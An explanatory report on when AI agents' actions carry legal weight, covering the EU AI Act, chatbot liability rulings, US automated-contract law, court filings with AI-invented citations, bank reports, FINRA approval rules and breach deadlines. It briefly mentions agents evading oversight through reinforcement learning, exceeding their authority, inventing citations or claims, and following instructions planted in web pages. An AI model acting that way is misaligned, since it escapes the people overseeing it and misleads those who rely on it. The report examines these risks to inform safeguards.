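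Nannini and colleagues identify several duties that are especially hard to meet with agents. To secure an agent, its provider needs to limit the agent's permissions in the software around the model, because an instruction to the model is not a reliable barrier. Oversight is also harder because reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, could lead an agent to evade it. An agent's behaviour can also drift after launch as it adapts to new information. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its provider cannot trace this drift.

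None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by Annex I, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendment was in force by late July.

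One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates.

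Some agents may avoid the duties for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that an Annex III system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives companies a reason to launch early, but the advantage may not last, because agent vendors often replace the underlying model or add tools. It is unclear which of these updates count as substantial, and Nannini and colleagues see a similar difficulty in separating expected adaptation from a substantial modification.

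The amendment also gives the AI Office, a part of the Commission, exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. If OpenAI sells an agent built on its own model, the AI Office supervises it, but if an unrelated company builds an agent on the same model, a national authority will usually supervise it.

### Criticism of the Act's approach to agents

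The most basic objection is that the Act may not cover everything agents do. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (MLex, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

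This worry seems weak for the agents companies use today. The definition includes systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs, including decisions, can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that sends an email or changes a record does this. Nannini and colleagues find that agents satisfy every part of the definition.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a fixed intended purpose its "foundational flaw". An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so it may do things that its provider never planned. The paper also argues that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when several companies' agents work together.

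Suppose a manager asks a general office agent to clear an inbox containing 60 job applications, and the agent decides to rank them and archive the weakest. If the vendor never excluded recruitment, the draft guidelines handle the case well, because the product was probably high-risk from the start. If the vendor did exclude it, the agent has performed a task listed in Annex III that neither the vendor nor the manager intended. Article 25 makes a company responsible when it modifies a system's purpose, but a vague request probably doesn't do that. The vendor could block such tasks in the software, but the classification rules require only that its materials exclude them.

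The Commission has not resolved these questions. It describes its views on agents as "only preliminary" and says it will consider further strategies if needed. It has also invited bids for technical work on AI safety, including work on testing agents. Nannini and colleagues report that The Future Society, a nonprofit, expects that the standards now being drafted will not cover some of the dangers of agents. According to Uuk, the Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act, discussed in November 2026 whether to work on agents.

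### Costly actions outside the category

Even if authorities could always establish an agent's purpose, many expensive or irreversible actions would remain outside the high-risk category. The Act's high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not to protect a company from a bad contract, a missed deadline or a payment to the wrong supplier.

An agent that chooses a supplier and signs a €5 million order is not doing anything listed in Annex III. The Commission states that a system for selecting tender offers is not high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one. It becomes high-risk if it in effect evaluates the person rather than the offer. A company could therefore let an agent place the €5 million order without taking on any high-risk duties, but it would have those duties if the agent ranked freelance designers by their past performance.

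Annex III covers AI that helps judges to research or interpret the facts and the law, or to apply the law to a case. The Commission says that this does not include systems used by the parties or their lawyers, such as tools that help lawyers to submit procedural documents. If a company's agent files a defence in the wrong court or concedes a claim by mistake, the company may lose the case, but that does not make the agent high-risk. The bank's mistaken report to its regulator is also outside the category, since filing reports with a financial regulator is not a listed use.

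Nannini and colleagues mark recruitment agents as high-risk in their table of common agents. A finance agent that checks invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness, because the Commission leaves out systems that check only the credit of companies. Coding agents and customer-service agents that issue refunds mainly have to meet transparency rules, though other laws may apply to what coding agents produce.

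The high-risk category includes some actions with modest consequences. The Commission counts refusing a leave request as a decision about the terms of someone's work, so an agent that decides leave requests could be high-risk, even though a manager can reverse a refusal the same day. An agent that allocates desks would not be, because that is day-to-day management.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act only encourages companies to follow the high-risk requirements for systems outside the category. Annex III is unlikely to expand to cover costly contracts. The Commission reviews the list every year, but a new use must pose a risk comparable to that of the uses already listed, and a company's own financial loss does not threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies therefore have to look to contract law to judge when an agent's message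 or signature commits them.

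## Making promises and contracts for a company

A company can become liable for an automated message without signing anything. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page on the airline's website that explained this. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

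Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

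Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, its statement was misleading, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, since customers had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. Relying on it cost Moffatt money, because Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at short notice for the full fare. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between the full fare and the C$979.48 the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

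The tribunal found Air Canada liable because the airline had carelessly given a customer wrong information through its chatbot and the customer had acted on it. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding promise. Sending a message can therefore be a high-impact action even if the agent has no tool for signing contracts or paying refunds. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it.

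### Later rulings on chatbots

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A chatbot run by Aesthetify, which sells cosmetic treatments, wrongly told visitors that the company's two managing directors were medical specialists. The website itself had never described them that way, according to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The association sought and won an injunction under unfair-competition law, not compensation for a patient's loss. The court allowed an appeal, so the judgment was not yet final in June, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS.

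China's Hangzhou Internet Court decided differently in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the system promised compensation if its answer was wrong. The court rejected Liang's claim. According to the news outlet Sixth Tone, it held that an AI cannot make legally binding statements of intent by itself, and that the developer had not authorised this one to make them on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

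The facts explain some of the difference. Air Canada's website chatbot was there to answer questions about the airline's own tickets, whereas Liang used an AI system to look up another organisation. But Gowling WLG takes the Chinese ruling to mean that an AI cannot act as a company's agent or representative at all. On that reading, a Chinese court might not hold even an airline to its own chatbot's promise, though the airline could still be liable for carelessness.

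*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that US courts had not decided a similar case by June 2026. It also cautions that neither the Canadian nor the German ruling came from a high-level court. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

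### Actual and apparent authority

The Hangzhou court asked whether the company had authorised the statement. The same question arises in the law of agency, which covers when one person can legally bind another and recognises both actual and apparent authority. A sales assistant has actual authority to do whatever the employer has told or allowed them to do. The assistant has apparent authority to do something if the employer's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe the assistant may do it, even if the employer has privately forbidden it. For this reason, a shop that puts someone behind the till cannot easily tell a customer afterwards that the assistant had no right to give discounts.

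*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies agency law to a customer-service chatbot that issued a discount code. The business called the code invalid, cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The chatbot's rules and scripts correspond to actual authority, and what the business led its customers to expect corresponds to apparent authority.

These rules apply to an AI agent only by analogy, because software is not a person, but they still matter to a company that tries to control its agent through instructions. If the company tells its agent never to offer a discount above 10 percent, that instruction limits only the agent's actual authority. A customer offered 30 percent cannot see the instruction and may be entitled to rely on the offer. The company is safer if its software blocks larger discounts, or if it tells customers that a person must confirm them.

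### US statutes on automated contracts

Software could form contracts in the United States long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is in force in the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It applies to "electronic agents", meaning programs that can start an action or respond to one without a person's review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that this definition probably covers today's AI agents.

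Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. According to the official comment on the section, the intention a contract needs comes from the way people program and use the machine.

Section 14 removes only that objection. The parties must still have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from their conduct. Ordinary contract law decides whether there was an offer and an acceptance, and what the terms are.

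The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) covers interstate and foreign commerce, including in New York. Under E-SIGN, a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable, so that depends on other law. Under section 9 of UETA, a record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which under the official comment includes acts of their electronic agent. A company can argue that an order placed by a hacker with a stolen password was not its act, but it can't easily argue this about an order placed by its own agent.

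### An order a hundred times too large

Suppose a restaurant chain tells its AI purchasing agent to order 20,000 takeaway boxes. The boxes come in cases of 100 at $30 a case, so the agent should order 200 cases for $6,000. Instead, it enters 20,000 in the field for the number of cases. The supplier's system confirms the order within seconds, and the chain now owes $600,000.

A contract probably exists, because the agent's order was an offer and the supplier's confirmation accepted it. Under section 14, this is so even though nobody at either company reviewed the order or the confirmation. The chain could usually have withdrawn the order before the supplier accepted it, but automated acceptance leaves almost no time for that.

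In a similar case described in the official comments, a company's computer, programmed to reorder stock "within particular parameters", issues a purchase order in the company's name, and the order is attributable to the company. The chain could argue that its order was not its act because 20,000 cases was far outside its agent's parameters. That argument is weak if the limit existed only in the agent's instructions, where the supplier couldn't see it, and much stronger if the two companies had agreed on a maximum order.

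Section 10 of UETA, which Massachusetts has enacted as *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, sets out who can escape a mistake. It has three rules:

- **An agreed check.** If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following it too.
- **A person's slip.** An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it.
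- **Everything else.** The parties' contract and the general law, including the law of mistake, decide.

The second rule protects a person who types 20 instead of 2 in an automated shop. According to the official comment, it applies only to human errors, so it does not help the restaurant chain. An electronic agent's own error is a "system error", which falls under one of the other two rules. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule more broadly, as letting people escape purchases that an agent made for them if they had no chance to correct an error. Section 10 fits the narrower reading better, since it refers to an error "made by the individual". The rule might still protect a consumer who gives a wrong instruction to a shopping agent that another company runs.

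Under the second rule, customers of a company that sells through an agent keep their right to cancel even if the company's terms say otherwise, because the parties cannot vary the rule by agreement. The company can avoid such cancellations by showing the customer the full order and asking for confirmation before completing it.

The first rule could let the chain cancel the order if it and the supplier had agreed on a check in advance. For example, their contract might require both systems to hold any order more than five times the usual size. The chain could then cancel if its system ran the check but missed the error because of a fault, and the supplier's system skipped a check that would have caught it. If the chain skipped the check and the supplier ran it, the supplier could cancel instead.

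Without such a procedure, the chain has to rely on the general law of mistake. Its chances are best if the supplier had reason to know about the error and the chain did not bear the risk of it. A sales manager would have had reason to know if they remembered that the chain always buys 200 cases and accepted the order anyway. It is less clear what a supplier has reason to know when its software accepts the order and no employee sees it.

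### Mistakes between automated traders

Singapore's highest court considered that problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that worked without human involvement. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its own programs, which then stopped receiving prices from other exchanges. Orders on its platform became scarce. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the software would always have a number to work with. When the platform automatically closed out two customers' positions, it bought ether for them at that price, although the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

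In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 must have known it.

The court ruled against Quoine by four judges to one, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The majority held that the programs had formed valid contracts even though nobody knew about the trades in advance. The judges therefore examined what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and meaning to take advantage. They found that he had not, and that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected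 happened. They also found that the customers were mistaken only about how reliably the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades.

Quoine's contract described a completed order as "irreversible". A risk statement on its website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges found no term that allowed Quoine to cancel on its own. The parties could have negotiated a right to review trades but had not, and the majority refused to give them "another last look" afterwards.

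Under this approach, the restaurant chain would probably be held to its order for the boxes. The supplier's programmers wrote software to accept orders, not to profit from other companies' mistakes, and nobody at the supplier noticed the error before the system accepted the order. But *Quoine* is not binding in the United States, and its reasoning was about deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, while an agent built on a language model may not. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose knowledge should count when such a system makes the contract. It is hard to rely on the programmer's knowledge if the programmer could not have predicted the action.

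### The UN's model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations body for trade law adopted in July 2024, covers both kinds of program. It is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Like UETA, it protects a contract from being challenged solely because no person reviewed it.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by any procedure the parties have agreed on. Without one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists facts that may identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The restaurant chain could still have a claim against the company that sold it the agent, but the Model Law does not cover that relationship.

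Article 8, which countries can leave out, offers an escape. The supplier could not rely on the order if two conditions were met:

- the chain could not reasonably have expected its agent to place such an order
- the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the chain did not expect it

This is more generous than *Quoine*, because the chain would not have to show that anyone meant to exploit its mistake. The chain may still fail the first condition if its own tests had shown that the agent sometimes confuses boxes with cases, because it could then have expected a large order. The second would depend on the supplier's records, and years of orders for 200 cases would help the chain. Article 8 also covers interference by third parties, so it might protect a company whose agent followed an instruction an attacker had planted in a web page.

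Companies can settle these matters by contract without waiting for legislation, because both articles apply only where the parties have not agreed otherwise. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are preparing standard clauses for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

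### Agents that shop on other companies' websites

The most prominent US decision on a shopping agent concerns anti-hacking law, not contracts. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon had obtained an order blocking the agent, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August 2026. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that no court had faced this question before.

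The decision fits the general pattern of attributing an agent's acts to whoever gave it the task. But it concerns only one statute and an agent that worked through customers' own accounts and devices. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm advising retailers, points out that retailers can still try to enforce their terms of service or bring other contract claims.

Those terms are a risk for any company whose agent buys online. An agent may click "I agree" on a page that no employee sees, and the terms may appear only at the moment of purchase. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that it then becomes harder to tell whether agreement lies in the original instruction, the user's standing settings or the agent's final click. The answer may affect which terms apply. A company that told its agent to buy a software licence clearly agreed to pay for one, but it is more open to dispute whether it also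 agreed to a clause making it pay the seller's legal costs.

### Contract triggers and money limits

The cases and statutes point to specific actions that software or a reviewer can look for, while legal significance is too vague to use as a trigger. UNCITRAL's Model Law names offers, acceptances, modifications and terminations as actions an automated system can carry out. *Moffatt* adds statements that customers rely on. A company can let the agent take some of these actions alone below a money limit, but a limit does not work for all of them.

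| Trigger | What to look for | Does a money limit work? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts terms | An order, a signature or a click on "I agree" | Yes, if a person has already approved the terms |
| Quotes a price or refund | A figure, discount or refund rule in an outgoing message | Yes for one customer's price or refund, no for a general rule |
| Changes an agreement | A new price, quantity, deadline or clause | Only if the change affects nothing but price or quantity |
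| Ends an agreement | A cancellation or a notice of non-renewal | Rarely |
| Waives a right | Wording that gives up a payment, deadline or claim | Only for a fixed sum, such as a late fee |
| Admits fault | Wording that accepts blame for a loss | No |

A limit of $10,000 per order would have allowed the restaurant chain's correct order and blocked the wrong one. The limit should also cover total spending over a day or a week. Otherwise, an agent could repeat the correct $6,000 order 100 times and commit the chain to the same $600,000 without any order reaching the limit.

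Dollar limits work less well for statements about policy. The chatbot's answer cost Air Canada C$650.88 in damages, an amount many companies would let an agent refund without approval. But if 1,000 customers had relied on the same answer, the airline would have owed about C$650,000. Requiring approval for every quoted fare would make a customer-service agent useless, so a better test is whether the message matches the company's current prices and rules. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the correct policy on Air Canada's own website would have exposed the error.

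When an agent accepts terms, it may commit the company to obligations that matter more than the price. A $20 monthly subscription can come with automatic renewal, a duty to cover the seller's losses or permission for the seller to reuse the company's data. If the agent buys only under a contract that a lawyer has already approved, these terms are settled and a spending limit is enough, but if it finds new terms at checkout, it should stop.

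Ending an agreement can cost a company far more than keeping it. An agent looking for savings might cancel an insurance policy that costs $900 a year, and a fire the next month could leave the company with an uninsured loss of $2 million. An agent can also commit a company by doing nothing, for instance by missing the deadline to stop a three-year renewal. A check on the agent's tool calls would not catch this, because the agent makes no call, so the company needs a separate reminder of such dates.

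An admission of fault usually contains no amount. If a plumbing company's agent writes "our fitting caused the leak", the company does not yet know whether the customer has a wet carpet or a ruined building. The agent could offer a $50 goodwill payment if that is within its limit and the message does not accept blame. The bank's email to its overcharged customer is easier to assess because the bank knows how much it took, but other customers with the same charge could also use the admission.

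Orders and signatures are the easiest of these actions to detect because they normally go through a dedicated tool. Promises, waivers and admissions can appear in any email, so the company has to check what the agent writes as well as which tools it uses. It can use fixed templates for sensitive subjects or have software flag risky wording for a person to read, though both methods will miss some phrasings. Other laws may also require checks on the text, for example if it asks a customer for consent or makes a statement that financial rules regulate.

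## Submitting filings and regulated disclosures

When a company files a document with a court or regulator, it vouches that the contents are true, and a named person often has to sign for that. Someone who signs a US tax return, for example, does so under penalty of perjury. An agent can fill in and send the return, but it cannot take responsibility for it.

A filing can also have legal effect as soon as it arrives. An appeal keeps a case open if it reaches the court by the deadline, but may have no effect if it arrives a day late. A listed company's report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appears on a public website, and investors may trade on it within minutes. A later correction cannot undo those trades.

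Like orders and signatures, many filings go through a dedicated tool, where software can stop the agent. Other regulated statements are ordinary emails or web posts, and some duties apply even when the agent sends nothing.

### Court filings

Under Rule 11, which applies to civil cases in US federal trial courts, a lawyer certifies by signing or filing a document that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports what they say. Appeals courts have their own rules, with similar consequences.

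In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Their opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and twice attributed quotations to opinions that do not contain them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Counsel, We're Having a Hard Time Believing That* (2025). The lawyers blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. They eventually admitted that they had not checked the citations before filing and that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission, as ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports.

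According to the summary published with the ruling, the lawyers broke procedural and ethical rules by signing and filing the briefs, and those rules apply however a lawyer prepares the text. This puts the trigger at submission. Once a lawyer files a brief, the other side and the judges have to deal with any invented case in it, not just colleagues who read the draft.

The lawyers' motion to correct the brief made matters worse because it contained further false statements. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court wrote that it might have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised in that motion. An honest correction can reduce the penalty, but a court may still refuse to accept a new brief. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), an appellant in Oregon asked to replace a brief that attributed false quotations and legal claims to real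 cases. The court refused because the opponent had already answered the first brief and would have had to answer a substantially rewritten one. The court struck out the original and ordered the appellant to explain why it should not dismiss the appeal.

Clients can suffer too, although the immigrants in *LNU* won their appeal. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery in which the plaintiffs' side filed briefs with fake citations and quotations. The judge found that one of the plaintiffs had probably used AI to draft the briefs. The judge did not fine the plaintiffs, because Rule 11 exempts clients with lawyers from fines for unfounded legal arguments, but permanently dismissed their claims. Vaquill reports that penalties and legal fees came to $110,204.38. A company whose agent drafts its briefs could likewise lose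 its case, even if the lawyer who signs them pays the fine.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public list of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The list grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October, about five a day. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases. Of the 587 that involve lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction, by Vaquill's count, and where the list gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000. The list cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many have errors that went unnoticed.

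Software could catch some of these errors before submission by looking up every cited case in a legal database. This check would have caught the two invented cases in *LNU* but not the false quotations from real cases in *Williams*, so someone also has to compare each quotation and legal claim with the opinion. This comparison is still necessary with specialist tools, since one lawyer whom a court criticised in April 2026 had used a research product made for lawyers.

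### Suspicious activity reports

US banks must file a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when they suspect a transaction involves crime. Suppose a café's account that normally takes in $20,000 a month receives $180,000 from overseas in one week and sends nearly all of it to a third country. An agent could do much of the work on the report, but mistakes matter more at some steps than at others.

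| Step | What happens | Who can do it | Trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software notices the transfers and opens an alert | Agent | No |
| Narrative | Someone gathers the records and explains what looks suspicious | Agent drafts, investigator checks | No |
| Decision | The bank reports the café or closes the alert | Person | Yes |
| Submission | The report goes to FinCEN's electronic filing system | Agent, if a person has approved that exact version | Yes |
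| Secrecy | The bank keeps the report from the café | Everyone, including agents that talk to customers | Yes |
| Deadline | The bank normally has 30 days to file | Agent tracks the date and alerts a person | Yes, as the date approaches |

This division is sensible, but the law does not require it. The reporting rule puts the duty on the bank and lets the bank decide which employee makes the judgment.

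The café's owner will never see the narrative, so if an agent invents a link between the owner and a known criminal, the owner cannot object and the police may open an investigation. A human investigator should therefore trace each statement to a bank record before anyone decides whether to file.

Closing an alert is as much a decision as filing a report, even though it may look routine. Hsu and colleagues describe a finance agent that monitors trading, closes low-scoring alerts with a written reason and escalates any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern. A bank could handle money-laundering alerts the same way, but no report would be filed for the alerts the agent closed, so the bank would need people to recheck a sample of them. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors said it had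 left 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years.

Banks have less official guidance on checking such agents than on checking older software. Hsu and colleagues note that the model risk guidance federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 does not cover generative and agentic AI. The reporting duty still applies whatever tools the bank uses.

A routine message can be high-impact if it reveals something the law requires to be kept secret. Federal law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them, or from disclosing anything that would reveal the report. If the café's owner asks the bank's chatbot why a transfer is late, and the chatbot can read the investigation file, a truthful answer could break the law. Instructing the chatbot to keep quiet is a weak safeguard, so the bank should deny it access to the file.

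The 30 days run from when the bank first detects facts that may justify a report, and the bank can take up to 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. Under the US bank examiners' manual, the period starts when the bank knows, or has reason to suspect, that the activity is reportable. An automated alert alone does not start it. An agent makes the start date harder to determine. Suppose it examines the café's alert on 1 March and writes that the transfers look like money laundering, but no employee reads the note until 20 March. A cautious bank would count from 1 March, because it may have had reason to suspect on that day.

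### Certifying a company's accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States to certify its periodic financial reports. Each officer confirms that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement. They also certify that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

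The officers also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. If an agent records sales or matches invoices to payments, those controls have to cover the agent. An officer cannot tell from the final report alone that the agent entered a $3 million sale in the wrong quarter, so the company needs to check such entries as the agent makes them.

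Suppose the finance chief signs a report at 3 p.m. and an agent corrects a figure in it at 5 p.m., before submitting it. Even if the correction is right, the company has filed a report that its finance chief did not certify. The approval gate should lock the file when the officers sign and send it back to them if anything changes later. The same applies to the café report and the court brief, because an approval means little if the agent can still edit the text.

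### An approval gate set by law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, already requires a person to approve some messages before customers see them. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a "registered principal", a supervisor with the appropriate qualification, must approve each "retail communication" before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The firm must record the principal's name and the date of approval.

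A retail communication is written material that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Material that reaches 25 or fewer counts as correspondence, which firms supervise more flexibly. Exceptions include posts on interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.

The same email from an agent can therefore need approval or not depending on who else receives it. Suppose three advisers each have an agent, and each agent sends the same fund recommendation to ten clients in one week. Each agent has a record of only ten emails, but the firm has sent 30 and needed a principal's approval before the first. An alarm at the twenty-sixth email would come too late. The firm has to count recipients across all its agents and should get approval before sending any text that might reach more than 25 people.

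Under the rule, messages must also be fair and balanced, and firms may not make false, exaggerated or promissory claims. These standards can change, and a filter built on the old wording would then block lawful messages. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC has approved changes that will let brokers share targeted returns, which the older text largely prohibited.

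In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed loosening the approval requirement for retail communications by letting each firm decide which categories need approval before use. Firms would consider eight factors, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, and whether it contains a recommendation. This would replace a trigger with something closer to a set of scored factors. One reason for the proposal is that AI can produce messages faster and in larger numbers than principals can easily handle. Firms would remain fully responsible for the content and would have to keep evidence that they followed their procedures. Comments closed on 11 September, and FINRA would still need the SEC's approval to change the rule.

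FINRA's figures give a rough idea of how many violations get past human approval. Firms must file advertisements that contain certain fund rankings or comparisons they created themselves before using them, and a qualified principal must approve each advertisement before it is filed. Of the 1,315 that FINRA received from 2023 to 2025, 176, or about 13 percent, broke its rules despite that approval. FINRA considers that rate relatively low. The figures don't show how many bad advertisements the principals stopped.

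FINRA's advice on agents has become more specific. In December 2025, FINRA warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that agents might exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or take steps that are hard to trace, and suggested that firms consider where a human should oversee them. The next edition came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25 percent of member firms told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA now suggests giving agents narrow access that excludes systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, keeping detailed logs, and making clear who can shut an agent down.

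These are suggested practices, not new rules. The advice on access is stricter than requiring approval, because an agent with no connection to the payment system cannot make a bad payment, even one that a tired supervisor would have approved by reflex.

### Advertising claims

US law requires ordinary companies to have evidence for their advertising claims, although they do not need a registered principal to approve their advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. Suppose an agent writing a web page for a vacuum cleaner adds that it "removes 99 percent of allergens" because similar pages often say so. If the manufacturer publishes the page without ever having tested the claim, it breaks the rule, even if a test the following month supports the claim.

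The FTC applied this standard to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on general-purpose text, and the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim. The final order, issued that August, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence and requires it to email customers about the settlement. A person could have written Workado's advertisement without AI, but an agent makes the same mistake easier because it can produce a precise, plausible figure that nobody at the company has measured.

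Treating every advertisement as high-impact would hold up a lot of harmless text. Vague praise such as "our best vacuum yet" generally needs no proof, but numbers, comparisons with rivals and statements about health or safety do need it. A company can keep a list of approved claims with the evidence for each, and let the agent use them with their original wording and conditions. The conditions matter because a vacuum cleaner that removes 99 percent of allergens from a hard floor in a laboratory may do much worse on a carpet at home. Someone who can check the evidence would have to approve any new objective claim.

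### When waiting breaks the rule

An approval gate normally blocks an action if no one responds. This default is safe for a payment or an advertisement but dangerous for a notice with a legal deadline.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Suppose a retailer's security team confirms at 10 a.m. on Tuesday that a hacker has copied 8,000 customer records. The retailer's agent drafts an accurate notice within an hour and sends it to the privacy officer for approval. The officer is on leave until Monday, and nobody else can approve it. The retailer misses the deadline at 10 a.m. on Friday, even though the agent followed its instructions and had the notice ready on Tuesday.

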